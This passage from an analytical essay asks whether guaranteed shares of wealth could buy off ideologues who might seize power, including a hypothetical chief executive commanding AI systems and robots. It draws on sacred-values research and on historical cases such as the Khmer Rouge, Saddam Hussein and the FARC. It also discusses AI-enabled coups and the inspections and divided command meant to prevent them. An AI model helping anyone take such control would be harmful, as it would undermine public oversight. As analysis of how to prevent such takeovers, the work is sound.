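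There is some evidence that larger sums would have made things worse. In 2005, Atran's team asked families and supporters of Palestinian suicide bombers how much compensation a bomber's family should receive from its own society. Respondents found 100,000 dinars less acceptable than 10,000, and a million dinars (about $1.4 million) much less acceptable still. In later interviews, people said that a small payment could replace lost wages or a demolished house, but a large one would make it look as if the bomber had died for money. A chief executive who claimed to be acting for humanity would face the same suspicion if they accepted a guaranteed share.

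Atran's team has since found the effect elsewhere. The Dish's *Sacred Conflicts* (2012) quotes his summary of research among Indonesians, Indians, Afghans and Iranians as well as Israelis and Palestinians. Material incentives could backfire whether the value at stake was religious, such as Islamic law, or initially had no religious meaning, such as Iran's right to nuclear capability. The range of countries is reassuring, but it would be more so if the researchers had no stake in the original finding.

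Brain scans offer weaker support. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief*, a review of research on status and identity, describes two studies in which people showed less activity in brain regions linked to weighing costs and benefits when they said they would fight and die for sacred values. But the researchers had picked participants for their extreme views, so the finding may not apply to anyone else.

Sceptics can still argue that the absolutists were holding out for something better, such as glory or a reputation for toughness. Atran and Axelrod reply that anyone can explain any refusal this way after the event, and that doing so predicts nothing. They are right, but a negotiator cares more about whether a bigger offer would end the refusal than about what to call it, and researchers have so far tested only a narrow range of offers.

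The way an issue is presented can also lead people to see it as sacred. *The Cost of Conviction*, a summary of recent experiments, reports that people are less willing to compromise and more prone to outrage when they think about a problem in terms of sacred values instead of consequences. A clumsy offer might therefore turn an ordinary disagreement into a matter of principle.

The acceptance formula assumes that a larger share is never worse than a smaller one, which may be false for an absolutist. If the government doesn't know whether the chief executive is an absolutist, a very generous opening offer could calm him or convince him that his opponents are corrupt. It would be safer to begin with recognition, or by giving up something the government values, and to mention money later.

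### Certainty of victory

Althaus and his co-authors use ISIS's 2014 attempt to build a caliphate across Iraq and Syria as an example of how fanatics overestimate their chances. ISIS probably had tens of thousands of fighters at its peak and a budget of around $2 billion, while the United States, which backed the coalition against it, spent hundreds of billions of dollars a year on its armed forces. Religious fanatics may think God is on their side, and secular ones may trust in history, as Lenin did when he wrote in 1913 that Marxism "is omnipotent because it is true".

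A believer who thinks he has a 99% chance of winning will refuse any share offered by a government he thinks is only 90% likely to keep its word, even if his real chance of winning is 5%. His goal may be modest, and he may have no objection to trade, but he sees no reason to give something up for what he expects to get anyway. A selfish ruler who exaggerates his strength to get a larger share knows the truth and can settle once his bluff fails. The believer sincerely expects to win, and he may read a show of force as a test of his faith.

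Some believers would refuse an offer even if they expected a coup to fail. Althaus and his co-authors note that interviews with failed suicide bombers suggest many of them literally believe in heaven. If total control is worth 1 to a power-holder and martyrdom is worth 0.9, an attempted coup with only a 10% chance of success is worth 0.1 plus 0.9 times 0.9, or 0.91. A guaranteed share backed by a government he trusts 90% can never be worth more than 0.9. The threat of death makes a selfish ruler easier to satisfy, but it hardly affects this man.

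A superintelligent adviser might not cure an ideologue's overconfidence, even though it could presumably tell him that he was going to lose. Althaus and his co-authors suspect that many fanatics most want confirmation of what they already believe, and a ruler who trains his own AI systems could train them to provide it. He may eventually learn that he was wrong, but only after the war has started.

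An ideologue who is certain he will eventually win may also sign a deal he doesn't mean to keep, since he loses little by agreeing to a truce and gains time to rearm. Althaus and his co-authors argue that people find fanatics' threats more believable than their promises, because someone who thinks you are evil has little reason to keep his word to you. Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union agreed not to attack each other in 1939, and Germany invaded the Soviet Union less than two years later. So even when an ideologue accepts a deal, the other side may have good reason to refuse it.

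### Followers who punish compromise

In 1995, the Jewish extremist Yigal Amir murdered Israel's prime minister, Yitzhak Rabin, who had been willing to compromise with the Palestinians. Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, visited Jerusalem in search of peace in 1977, and Islamist soldiers from his own army killed him four years later. Neither man led a fanatical movement. A leader who did would have far more people around him willing to kill him for compromising.

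Such a leader may privately want the villa and the pension. If he would otherwise be 90% confident of receiving them, but thinks his followers have a chance f of killing him once he signs, his confidence falls to 0.9 × (1 − f). With an even chance of victory, he will refuse every share if f is above 44%. He looks like a true believer from outside, but he refuses because he is afraid of being seen taking money.

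An ideological leader may be unable even to discuss an offer. In the hospital experiment, readers punished Robert for hesitating as well as for choosing the money. They were most inclined to want him dismissed, or to end a friendship with him, when he deliberated for a long time and then kept the $1 million. A leader who spends months negotiating a payment runs a similar risk, which is one reason to keep the talks secret. Althaus and his co-authors also describe "purity spirals", in which members of a movement compete to show their loyalty by taking increasingly extreme positions. During Mao's Cultural Revolution, moderates could come to be treated as enemies even if their views had not changed.

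Some followers may never give up their cause. *What Sustains Wars* describes a study of inmates in 35 Spanish prisons. Over an average of more than four and a half years inside, convicted jihadists kept their sense of being one with their group and cause, while members of violent Latino gangs lost much of theirs. The difference seems to be between conviction and ordinary criminal ambition, though part of what lasted may have been faith in general, since Muslim prisoners who were not jihadists also held on to their religion.

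Other followers are much less committed than they look. Althaus and his co-authors cite survey evidence that 40% of Chinese Communist Party members believe in feng shui, which is hard to reconcile with Marxist materialism. They guess that only 5% to 25% of members are true believers. A leader who fears his movement may therefore be afraid of careerists who are only pretending to believe in front of one another.

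Learning what the others think might then make compromise safer. *Neuroimaging 'will to fight' for sacred values* reports an experiment with about 30 supporters of an Al Qaeda associate. When they learned that their peers were less willing than they were to fight and die for a value, they were outraged, but their own stated willingness also fell, for sacred and ordinary values alike. This is a little surprising, because *Neural and Behavioral Correlates of Sacred Values and Vulnerability to Violent Extremism* describes sacred values as hard to influence socially. A small experiment on stated willingness is weak evidence against that description, but it is a reason to find out what a movement's members believe before assuming that its leader cannot compromise.

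Advanced AI could free an ideologue from depending on human followers. A chief executive's robots will not assassinate him for making peace, as an Israeli extremist assassinated Yitzhak Rabin, so he could accept a deal that would get the leader of a fanatical human movement killed. But they also could not restrain him if he became more extreme than his own supporters. And if he had trained his AI systems to defend the doctrine even against himself, nobody, including him, could persuade his army to compromise.

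### Convictions that leave room for a deal

Most people with strong moral convictions don't have any of these problems to a serious degree. Althaus and his co-authors contrast fanatics with Martin Luther King Jr., whose views were radical for his time but who listened to evidence, built coalitions and rejected violence. They also imagine a "Bayesian Nazi", who holds monstrous opinions but treats them as probabilities and could therefore change his mind. Conviction still makes bargaining harder. A 2005 study they cite, by the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues, found that people with stronger moral convictions were less tolerant and cooperated less. Dr. Reeves, the coup leader in Forethought's scenario, may be nearer to King than to Hitler in this respect. Somebody might have persuaded him, or offered him a say in designing safeguards.

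Some ideologues want things that cost others no money to grant, such as an apology or a statement of recognition. Ginges and colleagues quote two interviews from June 2006. Ghazi Hamad, a spokesman for the Hamas-led government, wanted Israel to apologise for what happened to the Palestinians in 1948, after which the two sides could negotiate over the right of return. Isaac Ben Israel, a retired Israeli general, said that Israel could deal with Hamas once it felt that Hamas had recognised Israel's right to exist as a Jewish state.

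But neither side made these symbolic concessions, because such words are easy to say only for people who don't hold the opposing value. For Hamas, recognising Israel was itself a concession on a sacred value. The experiments also showed only that symbolic concessions made people less hostile, not that they would have signed an agreement. Atran and Axelrod suggest several ways to make such concessions easier, such as apologising only for what one sincerely regrets, or using the vagueness of a sacred value to drop an outdated claim without renouncing the value. Sadat did something similar when he came to regard his peace mission as sacred.

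A negotiator can also bargain with an ideologue whose goal is limited in scope. A religious community that wants to live under its own law in its own territory can have nearly everything it wants while everyone else does too, provided its members are free to leave. So can an environmentalist who wants to keep particular planets or forests untouched. Forethought points out that a majority might ban activities it hardly cares about even if a minority values them greatly. A group that fears such a ban may try to seize power just to protect its way of life, and a firm guarantee against the ban could remove that motive.

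Land is harder to divide when two groups want the same piece of it. The Al-Aqsa Mosque stands on the Temple Mount, the holiest site in Judaism, and nobody can build a second Temple Mount. Fearon doubted that truly indivisible issues cause many wars, because the side that gives way can usually receive something else in return. Sacred values are the exception, because offering compensation may offend the people who hold them.

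The findings suggest a different kind of offer to a chief executive who sincerely believes that nobody else can be trusted with his AI systems. The government could give up its own claim to command the systems and place them under the joint control of several independent bodies, instead of paying him to hand them over to the government. Each side would then give up a principle, which is closer to a tragic trade-off than a bribe. No one has tested such an offer, and it would not persuade a man who thinks that only he should rule.

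### What greater abundance would change

More wealth could let an ideologue achieve his goal without controlling everything, but only if the goal is finite. Ending hunger, curing every disease or restoring every forest may take more than the whole of today's economy, but would take only a small part of an economy a million times larger. Someone who wants as many happy minds as possible would still demand as large a share as before. Growth may even create more people like him, because the very rich have only the wants that are hardest to satisfy left to spend on, and for many people those may be ideological.

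Intolerant people object to what others do, so making them rich doesn't remove the objection, although wealth might let enemies live farther apart. A believer who can't bear to have heretics next door might ignore them if they lived in another galaxy, but a believer whose doctrine condemns heresy everywhere would not be satisfied. Distance also wouldn't resolve rival claims to a unique place such as Jerusalem.

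Abundance doesn't make a taboo trade-off acceptable, and the answers about bombers' families suggest that a bigger payment could be more offensive. Wealth also isn't evidence about who will win. If anything, a larger economy increases the prize that an overconfident ideologue expects to win. Defenders could spend some of their new wealth on making a coup much less likely to succeed, but this would deter him only if he noticed that his chances had fallen.

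Material offers are more promising with followers. If everyone received a generous dividend, the careerists in a movement would have more to lose from a war and less to gain from their leader's favour, so he might be able to make peace safely. But Althaus and his co-authors describe many recruits to fanatical movements as ordinary people desperate for meaning and certainty. These recruits could take the dividend and still turn on a leader who accepted a share.

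## Ideological rulers and movements that were offered terms

Ginges and colleagues made some settlers and refugees angrier by adding money to a hypothetical peace deal. Some ideological rulers and movements have had real deals to consider. Their responses fit the theory only roughly, partly because it is often unclear what they were offered.

### The Khmer Rouge's different answers

The Khmer Rouge, a communist movement led by Pol Pot, ruled Cambodia from 1975 to 1979 and caused the deaths of nearly 2 million people. A Vietnamese invasion then drove it to the Thai border, where it fought on for almost two decades.

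In 1991 the Khmer Rouge and three rival Cambodian factions signed a peace agreement in Paris. The United Nations would disarm all four armies and hold an election. The Khmer Rouge then refused to disarm and boycotted the vote. Stedman (2000), in *Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes*, examines leaders who use violence to wreck peace agreements. He cites interviews with Khmer Rouge officials and foot soldiers which suggest that the movement supported the agreement only while it looked like a way back to power. The movement's demands included expelling all ethnic Vietnamese from Cambodia. Stedman calls the Khmer Rouge a "total spoiler", meaning a party that wants all the power and will not change its goals for any concession.

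But the Khmer Rouge also had reason to be afraid. Pol Pot believed that the Americans were plotting to turn the four-party agreement into a two-party alliance that would use Western aid to destroy him. Conciliation Resources, a peacebuilding charity, recounts that the government and the royalists did sign a pact within a month of the Paris agreement. A mob organised by the ruling party also nearly lynched the Khmer Rouge's president, Khieu Samphan, when he arrived in the capital.

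The Khmer Rouge split in 1996 after a quarrel that began over property. Its defence minister, Son Sen, ordered the people of Pailin and Malai, two towns near the Thai border, to hand over their motorbikes, cows, trucks and sawmills, according to The Cambodia Daily's *The Veil of Secrecy is Lifting On the Last Days*. Y Chhean, the commander of Pailin, which was rich in gems, had already proposed peace talks at a congress of about 700 soldiers in 1994. Son Sen and the senior commander Ta Mok asked everyone who thought Y Chhean was a traitor to raise a hand. Nobody did, but he still feared for his life and secretly sent a friend to approach the government (The Cambodia Daily, *20 Years On, Historic Khmer Rouge Defection Remembered*).

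Ieng Sary, the Khmer Rouge's former foreign minister and Pol Pot's brother-in-law, completed the deal. The Kingdom of Cambodia's *Royal Decree* (1996) pardoned him for the death sentence a Cambodian court had passed in his absence in 1979, let him keep his property, and gave him amnesty from prosecution under the 1994 law that outlawed the Khmer Rouge. The Christian Science Monitor's *In the Zone* reports that his followers kept control of Pailin and a zone around it about 20 miles wide. Before the split, 80% of Pailin's gem revenue had gone to the Khmer Rouge leadership. When the reporter Claudia Rizzi visited four months after the formal defection, the former rebels were still making their own deals with Thai mining companies, and local sources agreed that the national treasury had received nothing.

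Ieng Sary seems to have been a selfish man among believers. He divided his time between a villa in Phnom Penh and a house in Pailin, and former colleagues accused him of embezzling millions of dollars from logging and gem mining (TimesLIVE's *Obituaries* (2013)). The Independent reported in 1996 that much of the quarrel was about dividing the profits from drugs and gems. But the accusations came from people he had deserted, and he is said to have lost his influence in 1993 for opposing a return to war. Money, fear and exhaustion probably all contributed to his defection.

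Ta Mok seemed much more committed. In a profile by Barber and Chea, defectors interviewed in 1995 said that he spent his timber money on the war and gave very little to his children. One of Ieng Sary's loyalists told Fitzgerald (1997), in *DNUM*, that when women in Malai asked Ta Mok in 1996 when the war would end, he answered "Never". The American journalist Nate Thayer, who met Ta Mok in 1997, thought that he had come to want a deal like Pailin's and that Pol Pot was the one opposing it. Several of Ta Mok's former comrades told The Cambodia Daily the reverse.

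There is no good evidence that anyone offered Pol Pot or Ta Mok the terms that Ieng Sary got, so their cases do not show that true believers refused what a greedy leader accepted. In early June 1997, a royalist general announced a deal for both men and Son Sen to go into exile, but Khmer Rouge radio denied that there had been any negotiations. On 9 June, the king said that he would never grant Pol Pot or Ta Mok an amnesty, and on 12 June, China ruled out giving them asylum (The Phnom Penh Post reported the sequence at the time). In the early hours of 10 June, Pol Pot's men killed Son Sen and his family. Pol Pot then fled from Ta Mok's troops. One of Ta Mok's commanders claims that Pol Pot was carrying $5 million in suitcases and hoped to reach another country. If so, he probably cared about more than the revolution. He died in Ta Mok's custody in 1998.

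The offer to Pailin greatly weakened the Khmer Rouge even without the top leaders. Peace Accords Matrix's *Cease Fire* estimates that the movement lost more than half its military strength in the defection. The rest of the movement collapsed within three years. Buying off the commanders who wanted to keep their sawmills left the others too weak to continue. This would be harder to do to a chief executive whose forces were robots, since robots own nothing that an offer could let them keep.

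### What Ieng Sary's amnesty was worth

In 2007 a tribunal created by Cambodia and the United Nations had Ieng Sary arrested. He protested that protection from all prosecution had been a non-negotiable condition of his defection. But the pardon decree mentioned only the 1979 sentence and the 1994 law, and when Cambodia and the UN agreed in 2003 to set up the tribunal, they let the judges decide how far the pardon went, as The Phnom Penh Post's *Royal pardon no saviour* reports.

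The judges of the Extraordinary Chambers in the Courts of Cambodia (ECCC) read the royal decree narrowly. The ECCC's *Decision on Ieng Sary's Rule 89 Preliminary Objections* (2011) points out that Cambodia had signed treaties obliging it to prosecute genocide, torture and the gravest war crimes. The decree could not cancel that obligation. Ieng Sary's trial opened in November 2011, but he died on 14 March 2013, before the court reached a verdict.

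He had enjoyed 11 years of comfort and freedom, so for a selfish man in his seventies the deal was still a good one. But the way it ended gave others less reason to trust the next offer. Khieu Samphan and Nuon Chea, Pol Pot's deputy, surrendered in December 1998 without any formal amnesty and later received life sentences. Ta Mok died in 2006 while awaiting trial. Some of the men who helped to capture him say they lured him out with a false promise of amnesty. A believer who saw this could refuse the next offer out of ordinary caution, and his enemies would probably still blame fanaticism.

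### Britain's approach to Germany in 1939

In July 1939, Helmuth Wohlthat, an economic official who worked for Hermann Göring, came to London for a whaling conference and talked privately with Sir Horace Wilson, the prime minister's closest adviser, and Robert Hudson, a junior trade minister. They discussed access to markets and raw materials, a joint approach to developing colonies in Africa, and arms limits. Hudson also suggested a large loan to help German industry convert to peacetime production. In return, Germany would give up aggression. The terms are more generous in the German record of these talks than in the British one, so it is hard to be sure how much Wilson offered.

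Hitler never replied. He signed a pact with the Soviet Union on 23 August and invaded Poland on 1 September.

Ideology is a strong explanation here, because Hitler had already said what he wanted. When the British ambassador raised the possibility of African colonies in March 1938, Hitler answered that the question could wait for years. In May 1939, he told his generals that the quarrel with Poland was really about living space in the east. Colonies and credit would have attracted a ruler who mainly wanted a richer Germany, but Hitler wanted inhabited land in Europe and intended to enslave, expel or kill many of the people living there.

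Hitler was willing to trade things he cared little about. On 25 August 1939, he offered to guarantee the British Empire if Britain let him settle matters with Poland. Britain could have kept nearly everything it owned by accepting, but no British government could decently have given him the one thing he wanted, a free hand against Poland.

This case still calls for caution. The offer was informal, and it leaked. Within days, Neville Chamberlain told Parliament that nobody had proposed a loan, so Hitler could reasonably have thought there was nothing to accept. He may also have taken the approach as a sign that Britain would abandon Poland, in which case the offer encouraged the war it was meant to prevent. The economic historian Adam Tooze adds that Germany was about to fall behind in the arms race, which gave Hitler a reason to fight sooner. This is Powell's argument about declining powers,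 and it would apply even to a ruler with no ideology. However, Germany was racing to arm itself mainly because of Hitler's plans for conquest.

### Mullah Omar and Osama bin Laden

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush demanded that the Taliban, the Islamist movement that ruled most of Afghanistan, hand over Osama bin Laden and close his training camps. The Taliban's leader, Mullah Omar, would presumably have kept his government if he had complied. The demand was much more a threat than a payment, so it is a weak test of whether money can buy off an ideologue. But Omar seemed to have little to lose by agreeing, since bin Laden was a foreigner who had brought sanctions and American missile strikes on Afghanistan.

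Omar refused to surrender bin Laden. An assembly of clerics gave him a way out by recommending that he ask bin Laden to leave voluntarily, but Omar did not insist that he go. He told the Voice of America that surrendering his guest would mean the end of Islam, which is how people talk about sacred values. Pashtun custom, which requires a host to protect his guest, was another reason to refuse.

Other evidence suggests that Omar misjudged the danger. Abdul Salam Zaeef, then the Taliban's ambassador to Pakistan, recalls in his memoirs that Omar saw less than a 10% chance of the Americans going beyond threats. If he believed that, he had little reason to give anything up, whatever his religion. Omar also had armed Arab fighters in his country and hardliners in his own movement, and either group might have turned on him if he had betrayed bin Laden.

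Omar's position was not always fixed. Prince Turki al-Faisal, then head of Saudi intelligence, says that Omar agreed in June 1998 to give bin Laden up but changed his mind that September, after the United States had fired cruise missiles at camps in Afghanistan. The Taliban denied promising this. If Turki is right, handing bin Laden over became unthinkable to Omar only after the United States used force. In October 2001, after the American bombing had begun, a senior Taliban official offered to send bin Laden to a third country if the bombing stopped and the Americans produced evidence. Bush rejected the offer, and nobody knows whether Omar would have honoured it.

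Omar lost power within three months and lived in hiding until he died in 2013. Selfishness is an unlikely explanation for his choice, since he gave up a state and the comforts that went with it. His losses don't show how much he acted out of faith and how much he misjudged what would happen.

### Saddam Hussein and exile

On 1 March 2003, the United Arab Emirates proposed that Iraq's ruler, Saddam Hussein, leave the country with his senior officials in return for safety abroad. On 17 March, US President George W. Bush gave him and his sons 48 hours to leave Iraq. Saddam stayed. American soldiers captured him that December, and an Iraqi court had him hanged in 2006.

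Saddam is included here mostly because people at the time explained his refusal by his character. He led a party with an Arab nationalist doctrine, but he often changed course to suit himself, and he lived in palaces. He also cared a great deal about how Arabs would remember him. He compared himself to Saladin, which made it hard for him to retire to a villa in Abu Dhabi. His desire for glory was selfish in a way, but a guaranteed share of abundance could not satisfy it.

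Misjudgement explains at least as much. After the invasion, Kevin Woods and colleagues interviewed captured officials and read captured documents for the American military's *Iraqi Perspectives Project* (2006). They found that Saddam had expected France and Russia to restrain the United States, and had doubted that the Americans would accept the casualties needed to take Baghdad. He had survived a war with them in 1991, and if he expected to survive another, even a safe exile would have looked like a bad bargain. He also had good reason to fear exile, since he had many enemies and the Americans wanted his lieutenants put on trial.

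Saddam may not have refused outright. The Spanish newspaper El País published notes of a February 2003 meeting at which Bush said that Saddam had apparently indicated he would leave if he could take $1 billion with him. Bush made clear that he would give no guarantees. Emirati officials said in 2005 that Saddam had secretly accepted their plan and that the Arab League had failed to take it up. Both stories are second-hand, and the Emiratis had an interest in theirs being believed. If either is true, a famous example of a ruler who could not be bought was really a dispute over terms, and perhaps Gaddafi's refusal in 2011 should be questioned in the same way.

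### Colombia's deal with the FARC

The Revolutionary Armed Forces of Colombia (FARC) began fighting the Colombian state in 1964 in the name of Marxism and poor farmers. They also kidnapped more than 20,000 people and earned a great deal from cocaine. In 2016, after four years of talks in Havana, their leaders signed a peace agreement. Voters narrowly rejected it in a referendum, but Congress approved a revised version that November.

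The agreement guaranteed the FARC's new political party ten of about 280 seats in Congress, five in each house, for two terms, until 2026, however few votes it won. The government also promised bodyguards for the movement's leaders and land reform, which had been its founding cause. Rank-and-file members received an amnesty for rebellion and a modest allowance. Commanders who confessed to serious crimes before a special court would avoid prison but spend five to eight years under restrictions and doing work for their victims. Officially, nobody got rich from the agreement. The FARC had to surrender their assets to compensate victims, and prosecutors complained that the list they submitted included household items such as brooms and orange squeezers.

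About 7,000 fighters disarmed in 2017, and UN monitors collected almost 9,000 weapons. In the 2018 election, the party won fewer than 60,000 votes for the Senate, about 0.3% of the total. It still took its ten guaranteed seats and has not gone back to war. Iván Duque, who had campaigned against the agreement, won the presidency that year, but the guarantee held under him. The Constitutional Court had ruled that the next three governments must carry out the agreement in good faith. In September 2025, the special court sentenced seven former commanders to eight years of restorative work for the kidnappings.

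Other parts went badly. More than 400 former fighters have been murdered since the agreement. Some FARC units never disarmed, and other armed groups moved into areas the movement had left. Iván Márquez, who had been the FARC's chief negotiator, never took up his guaranteed Senate seat. In 2019, he announced a return to arms. He said the state had betrayed the agreement, and pointed to the arrest of a fellow commander, Jesús Santrich, whom the United States wanted on drug charges. An outsider cannot tell whether Márquez was a disappointed believer, a frightened man or a trafficker protecting his business.

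The FARC surely accepted partly because they were losing. They had shrunk to less than half their peak strength, and the army had killed several of their top commanders. But they had been weak for years without surrendering, and the deal mostly gave them recognition, policy and a legal way to pursue their cause. They also had reason to insist on a guarantee. In the 1980s they had helped found a legal party, the Patriotic Union, and gunmen killed thousands of its members.

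Mozambique's RENAMO rebels accepted something similar in the 1990s. They were so brutal that people called them the Khmer Rouge of Africa, yet Stedman concludes that their leader, Afonso Dhlakama, mainly wanted to be recognised as a legitimate nationalist. Leaders of neighbouring countries received him as one despite their distaste. The UN envoy also had $15 million from Italy to turn the rebels into a political party, which he released as they complied. RENAMO lost the 1994 election and took its seats in parliament. The money helped, but it came with the status Dhlakama wanted, and he had no diamonds or other gems to pay for another war.

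An ideologue may have five reasons for refusing a material offer, but probably none was decisive for the FARC or RENAMO by the time they signed peace agreements. Their demands were finite and tolerable to others, and neither group still expected to win. A movement's doctrine and cruelty were poor predictors of whether it would make a deal.

### What an answer reveals

A government can see a power-holder's answer but not his reasons. According to Stedman, a party that signs an agreement and then stalls may be afraid to disarm, may want a better bargain, or may never have meant to keep its word. All three look alike for months but call for opposite responses, because protection reassures a frightened party but gives a committed enemy time to prepare.

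Even in hindsight, it can be hard to tell whether a leader wanted better terms or total victory. Jonas Savimbi, who led the Angolan rebel movement UNITA, lost an election in 1992 and went back to war. American officials thought he only wanted better terms, and offered concessions. About 300,000 people died. Stedman classes him as "greedy", meaning that his goals grew or shrank with the risks, but also says that he saw the conflict in all-or-nothing terms. If a specialist finds Savimbi hard to classify after the fact, a negotiator in the middle of a crisis can't expect to do much better.

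A selfish ruler has a reason to pose as a believer. If the chief executive with the robots would accept a billionth of the economy, he may get more by announcing that he is defending humanity and cannot be bought, because the government will then think it needs to offer something extraordinary. Dhlakama may have done a little of this. Concessions kept RENAMO in the peace process, but they also encouraged him to find new grievances, until the UN threatened to leave. The pose is risky, though, because the chief executive will find it awkward to accept money after saying he cannot be bought, and a government that believes him may decide that only force will work.

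A believer can instead accept a payment while he waits. The head of the UN mission in Cambodia thought Pol Pot's policy was to "talk and fight" at the same time. In Stedman's account, leaders like this comply just enough to seem sincere without weakening their armies. Signing an agreement is therefore much weaker evidence of sincerity than surrendering weapons. For the chief executive, the equivalent of surrendering weapons would be giving up the credentials that command his systems, though he might have kept a copy.

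Threats can also reveal motives, but they are dangerous. In early 1994, Rwanda's president, Juvénal Habyarimana, was stalling on a power-sharing agreement with Tutsi-led rebels. The UN threatened to withdraw its peacekeepers unless the parties complied. On 6 April, Habyarimana agreed to go ahead, which suggests to Stedman that he had wanted peace but feared extremists on his own side. Someone shot down his plane that night. The extremists wanted the UN gone anyway, and from its threat to leave, they could see that nobody would stop them. They began a genocide that killed more than 800,000 people.

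### A choice between two offers

A safer way to learn what someone wants is to let him choose. Insurers do this by offering a cheap policy with a large excess and an expensive policy with a small one, because careful drivers tend to pick the cheap policy. Economists call this *screening*. The government could offer the chief executive a vast private fortune with no public role, or a modest fortune with some lasting influence, such as a seat on the body that oversees advanced AI.

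Let r again be the part of the value he places on total control that comes from power over other people, whether he wants it for its own sake or for a doctrine. Suppose the fortune satisfies all his other wants and none of this one. The seat satisfies 80% of his other wants and 30% of his wish for power. If he trusts both promises equally, he prefers the fortune when

1 − r > 0.8 · (1 − r) + 0.3 · r

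which means when r is below 40%. The numbers are invented, but any such pair of offers has a dividing line somewhere. His choice tells the government which side of it he is on, provided that nothing else differs between the offers.

In the table, the power-holder thinks each promise has a 90% chance of being kept, unless the first column gives a different figure. He turns down both offers if a coup is worth more to him.

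| The power-holder | Value of a coup | Value of the fortune | Value of the seat | His answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly selfish (r = 20%), even chance of winning | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.63 | Takes the fortune |
| Mixed motives (r = 46%), even chance of winning | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.51 | Takes the seat |
| Mostly selfish (r = 20%), but trusts the promise of a fortune only 60% | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.63 | Takes the seat |
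| Mostly wants power (r = 80%), even chance of winning | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.36 | Refuses both |
| Mostly selfish (r = 20%), 80% sure of winning | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.63 | Refuses both |

Two men take the seat, one because he wants influence and the other because he thinks it will help him protect his money. Two others refuse every offer, and the government could not tell them apart from their answers alone. The last man in the table could be bought if the government convinced him that his coup would probably fail. The man above him would still refuse unless his chance of winning fell to about a third.

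Taking the fortune is better evidence of selfishness, but a believer might take it to pay for his cause, as Ta Mok spent his timber money on the war. Giving him homes, medical care and an income that stops if he funds a political movement would make this harder. The government would also have to ensure that he couldn't profit from the seat. Pailin was worth controlling for its gems alone, so Ieng Sary's interest in local power is weak evidence that he wanted to govern.

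His choice of influence doesn't show why he wants it, because vanity, conviction and the pleasure of giving orders would all lead him to take the seat. A third option, in which the government adopts part of his programme and he retires without office or credit, might separate these motives. It should attract someone who cares about the doctrine but not someone who wants to be in charge. Nobody seems to have tried this on a ruler, and a believer who thinks that only he can carry out the programme would also refuse.

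A leader offered a choice between money and influence knows that the government is watching what he picks. If choosing influence brings stricter inspections, a patient believer will ask for the money, and if believers get better terms, a selfish leader will pretend to have principles. The government can reduce this problem by imposing the same inspections and the same limits on his AI systems whichever offer he takes, and by letting him choose in private so that he doesn't have to impress his followers. His choice could then help the government design a reward he is less likely to regret accepting. It would still be reckless to relax the safeguards because he chose the money.

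## What the payment costs everyone else

Suppose the chief executive takes the fortune, hands over his robots and causes no more trouble. The people paying him will hardly notice the loss of a millionth of the economy, but the deal has other drawbacks for them. It shows ambitious people everywhere that a private army can be traded for a fortune, and the government may have promised something that did not belong to it.

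### Drawing in more claimants

When governments pay people who could seize power, a person can gain by looking able to seize it, whereas without payments he would have to do so. Someone who would never risk his life in a coup might still build the means to stage one so that the government will pay him to give them up.

Guaranteed shares would take little from everyone else unless many people received them. Giving a thousand people a millionth of all resources each would take 0.1% of the total, as would giving a million people a billionth each. Shares of a billionth would add up to a large fraction only if hundreds of millions of people claimed them, but at a millionth each, 100,000 claimants would already take 10% of everything.

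The danger can grow much faster. Suppose five people each have a 10% chance of seizing power. The chance that at least one succeeds is 41%. If a deal cuts each person's chance to 1%, the combined chance falls to about 5%. But if the payments encourage others to acquire the same power, the combined chance rises again, even if they all accept the same deal. With 53 such people, it exceeds the original 41%. Their shares, at a millionth each, would take only about 0.005% of all resources, so a government that watched only its budget would miss the problem.

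How many people would try to become claimants depends partly on what they would have otherwise. If about 8 billion people divided everything equally, each would get an eighth of a billionth. The satiable person in the earlier formula, who values a billionth half as much as the whole, would value that equal share 11% as much as the whole and a millionth 99.9% as much. He would accept almost an 89% chance of ending up with nothing for a chance at the millionth. If the economy then grew another thousandfold while his wants stayed the same, he would value his equal share more than 99% as much as the whole, and he would not accept even a 1% chance of losing it. Making ordinary people very comfortable may therefore be a good way to keep satiable people from becoming claimants.

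A government could also limit payments to people who held certain posts on a past date, so that nobody could qualify by becoming dangerous later. But if someone else later raises an army, the government will have the same reasons to pay him as it had to pay the original recipients. Its promise to pay nobody new is no more credible than its promise to keep paying them. Inspections and divided command over AI systems would probably discourage newcomers more than a cutoff date would, because they make it harder to build an army.

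### Trade or extortion

People pay both shopkeepers and kidnappers because they expect to be better off than if they refused. Moorhouse and MacAskill, in their Forethought essay on compromise, use an example to explain how the two payments differ. Bob cares a great deal about animals and Alice doesn't. If Alice threatens to mistreat animals unless Bob gives her money, Bob will probably wish she had never existed, whether he pays or not. After an ordinary trade, neither side has reason to think the other has made the world worse.

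Moorhouse and MacAskill worry that people with good values may be less willing to make threats, and so could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat. The two authors also doubt that everyone would agree to a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or that such a system would last.

A legal test can help sort the cases. Elhauge (2016), in *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings*, asks whether the threatened act would have happened even if nobody could have threatened it. If so, the speaker is giving a warning, and a deal can leave both sides better off. If not, the threat is contrived, and the law should stop the speaker from gaining by it.

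Suppose the chief executive has an even chance of seizing power, so a coup is worth 0.5 to him. If his present life is worth only 0.3, he will attempt the coup even if nobody can pay him, and his demand for money is a warning. If his present life is worth 0.8, he would leave the state alone if payment were impossible, so he has contrived the threat to get paid. A firm policy of never paying would therefore stop him only in the second case.

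By Elhauge's test, therefore, a man who really wants to overthrow the state has a better claim to be trading than one who is only pretending. That result is uncomfortable, but it doesn't make his demand respectable. Elhauge is concerned with threats to do something lawful, such as ending a contract, and notes that the law readily condemns threats to do something illegal. The test is useful here only for judging whether a payment would prevent a coup or just reward someone for pretending to want one.

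It is also hard to apply, because a contrived threat can be credible. Elhauge points out that making a threat can lead someone to carry it out when they otherwise wouldn't have, because of anger, concern for reputation or deliberate commitments. The contented chief executive might program his robots to attack if the government refuses to pay. The government would then be right to believe him, although he would never have attacked if he hadn't thought a threat could make him money.

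People also disagree about what counts as the normal state of affairs. The Alignment Forum post *extortion and trade negotiations* sets out conditions for extortion: giving in leaves the victim worse off than if nobody had made the threat, and carrying out the threat would hurt both sides. Both conditions depend on a default, meaning what would have happened otherwise. During the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans thought the default was that Cuba had no nuclear missiles, while the Soviet Union thought the default was that countries could station missiles on their allies' territory, as the United States was doing in Turkey.

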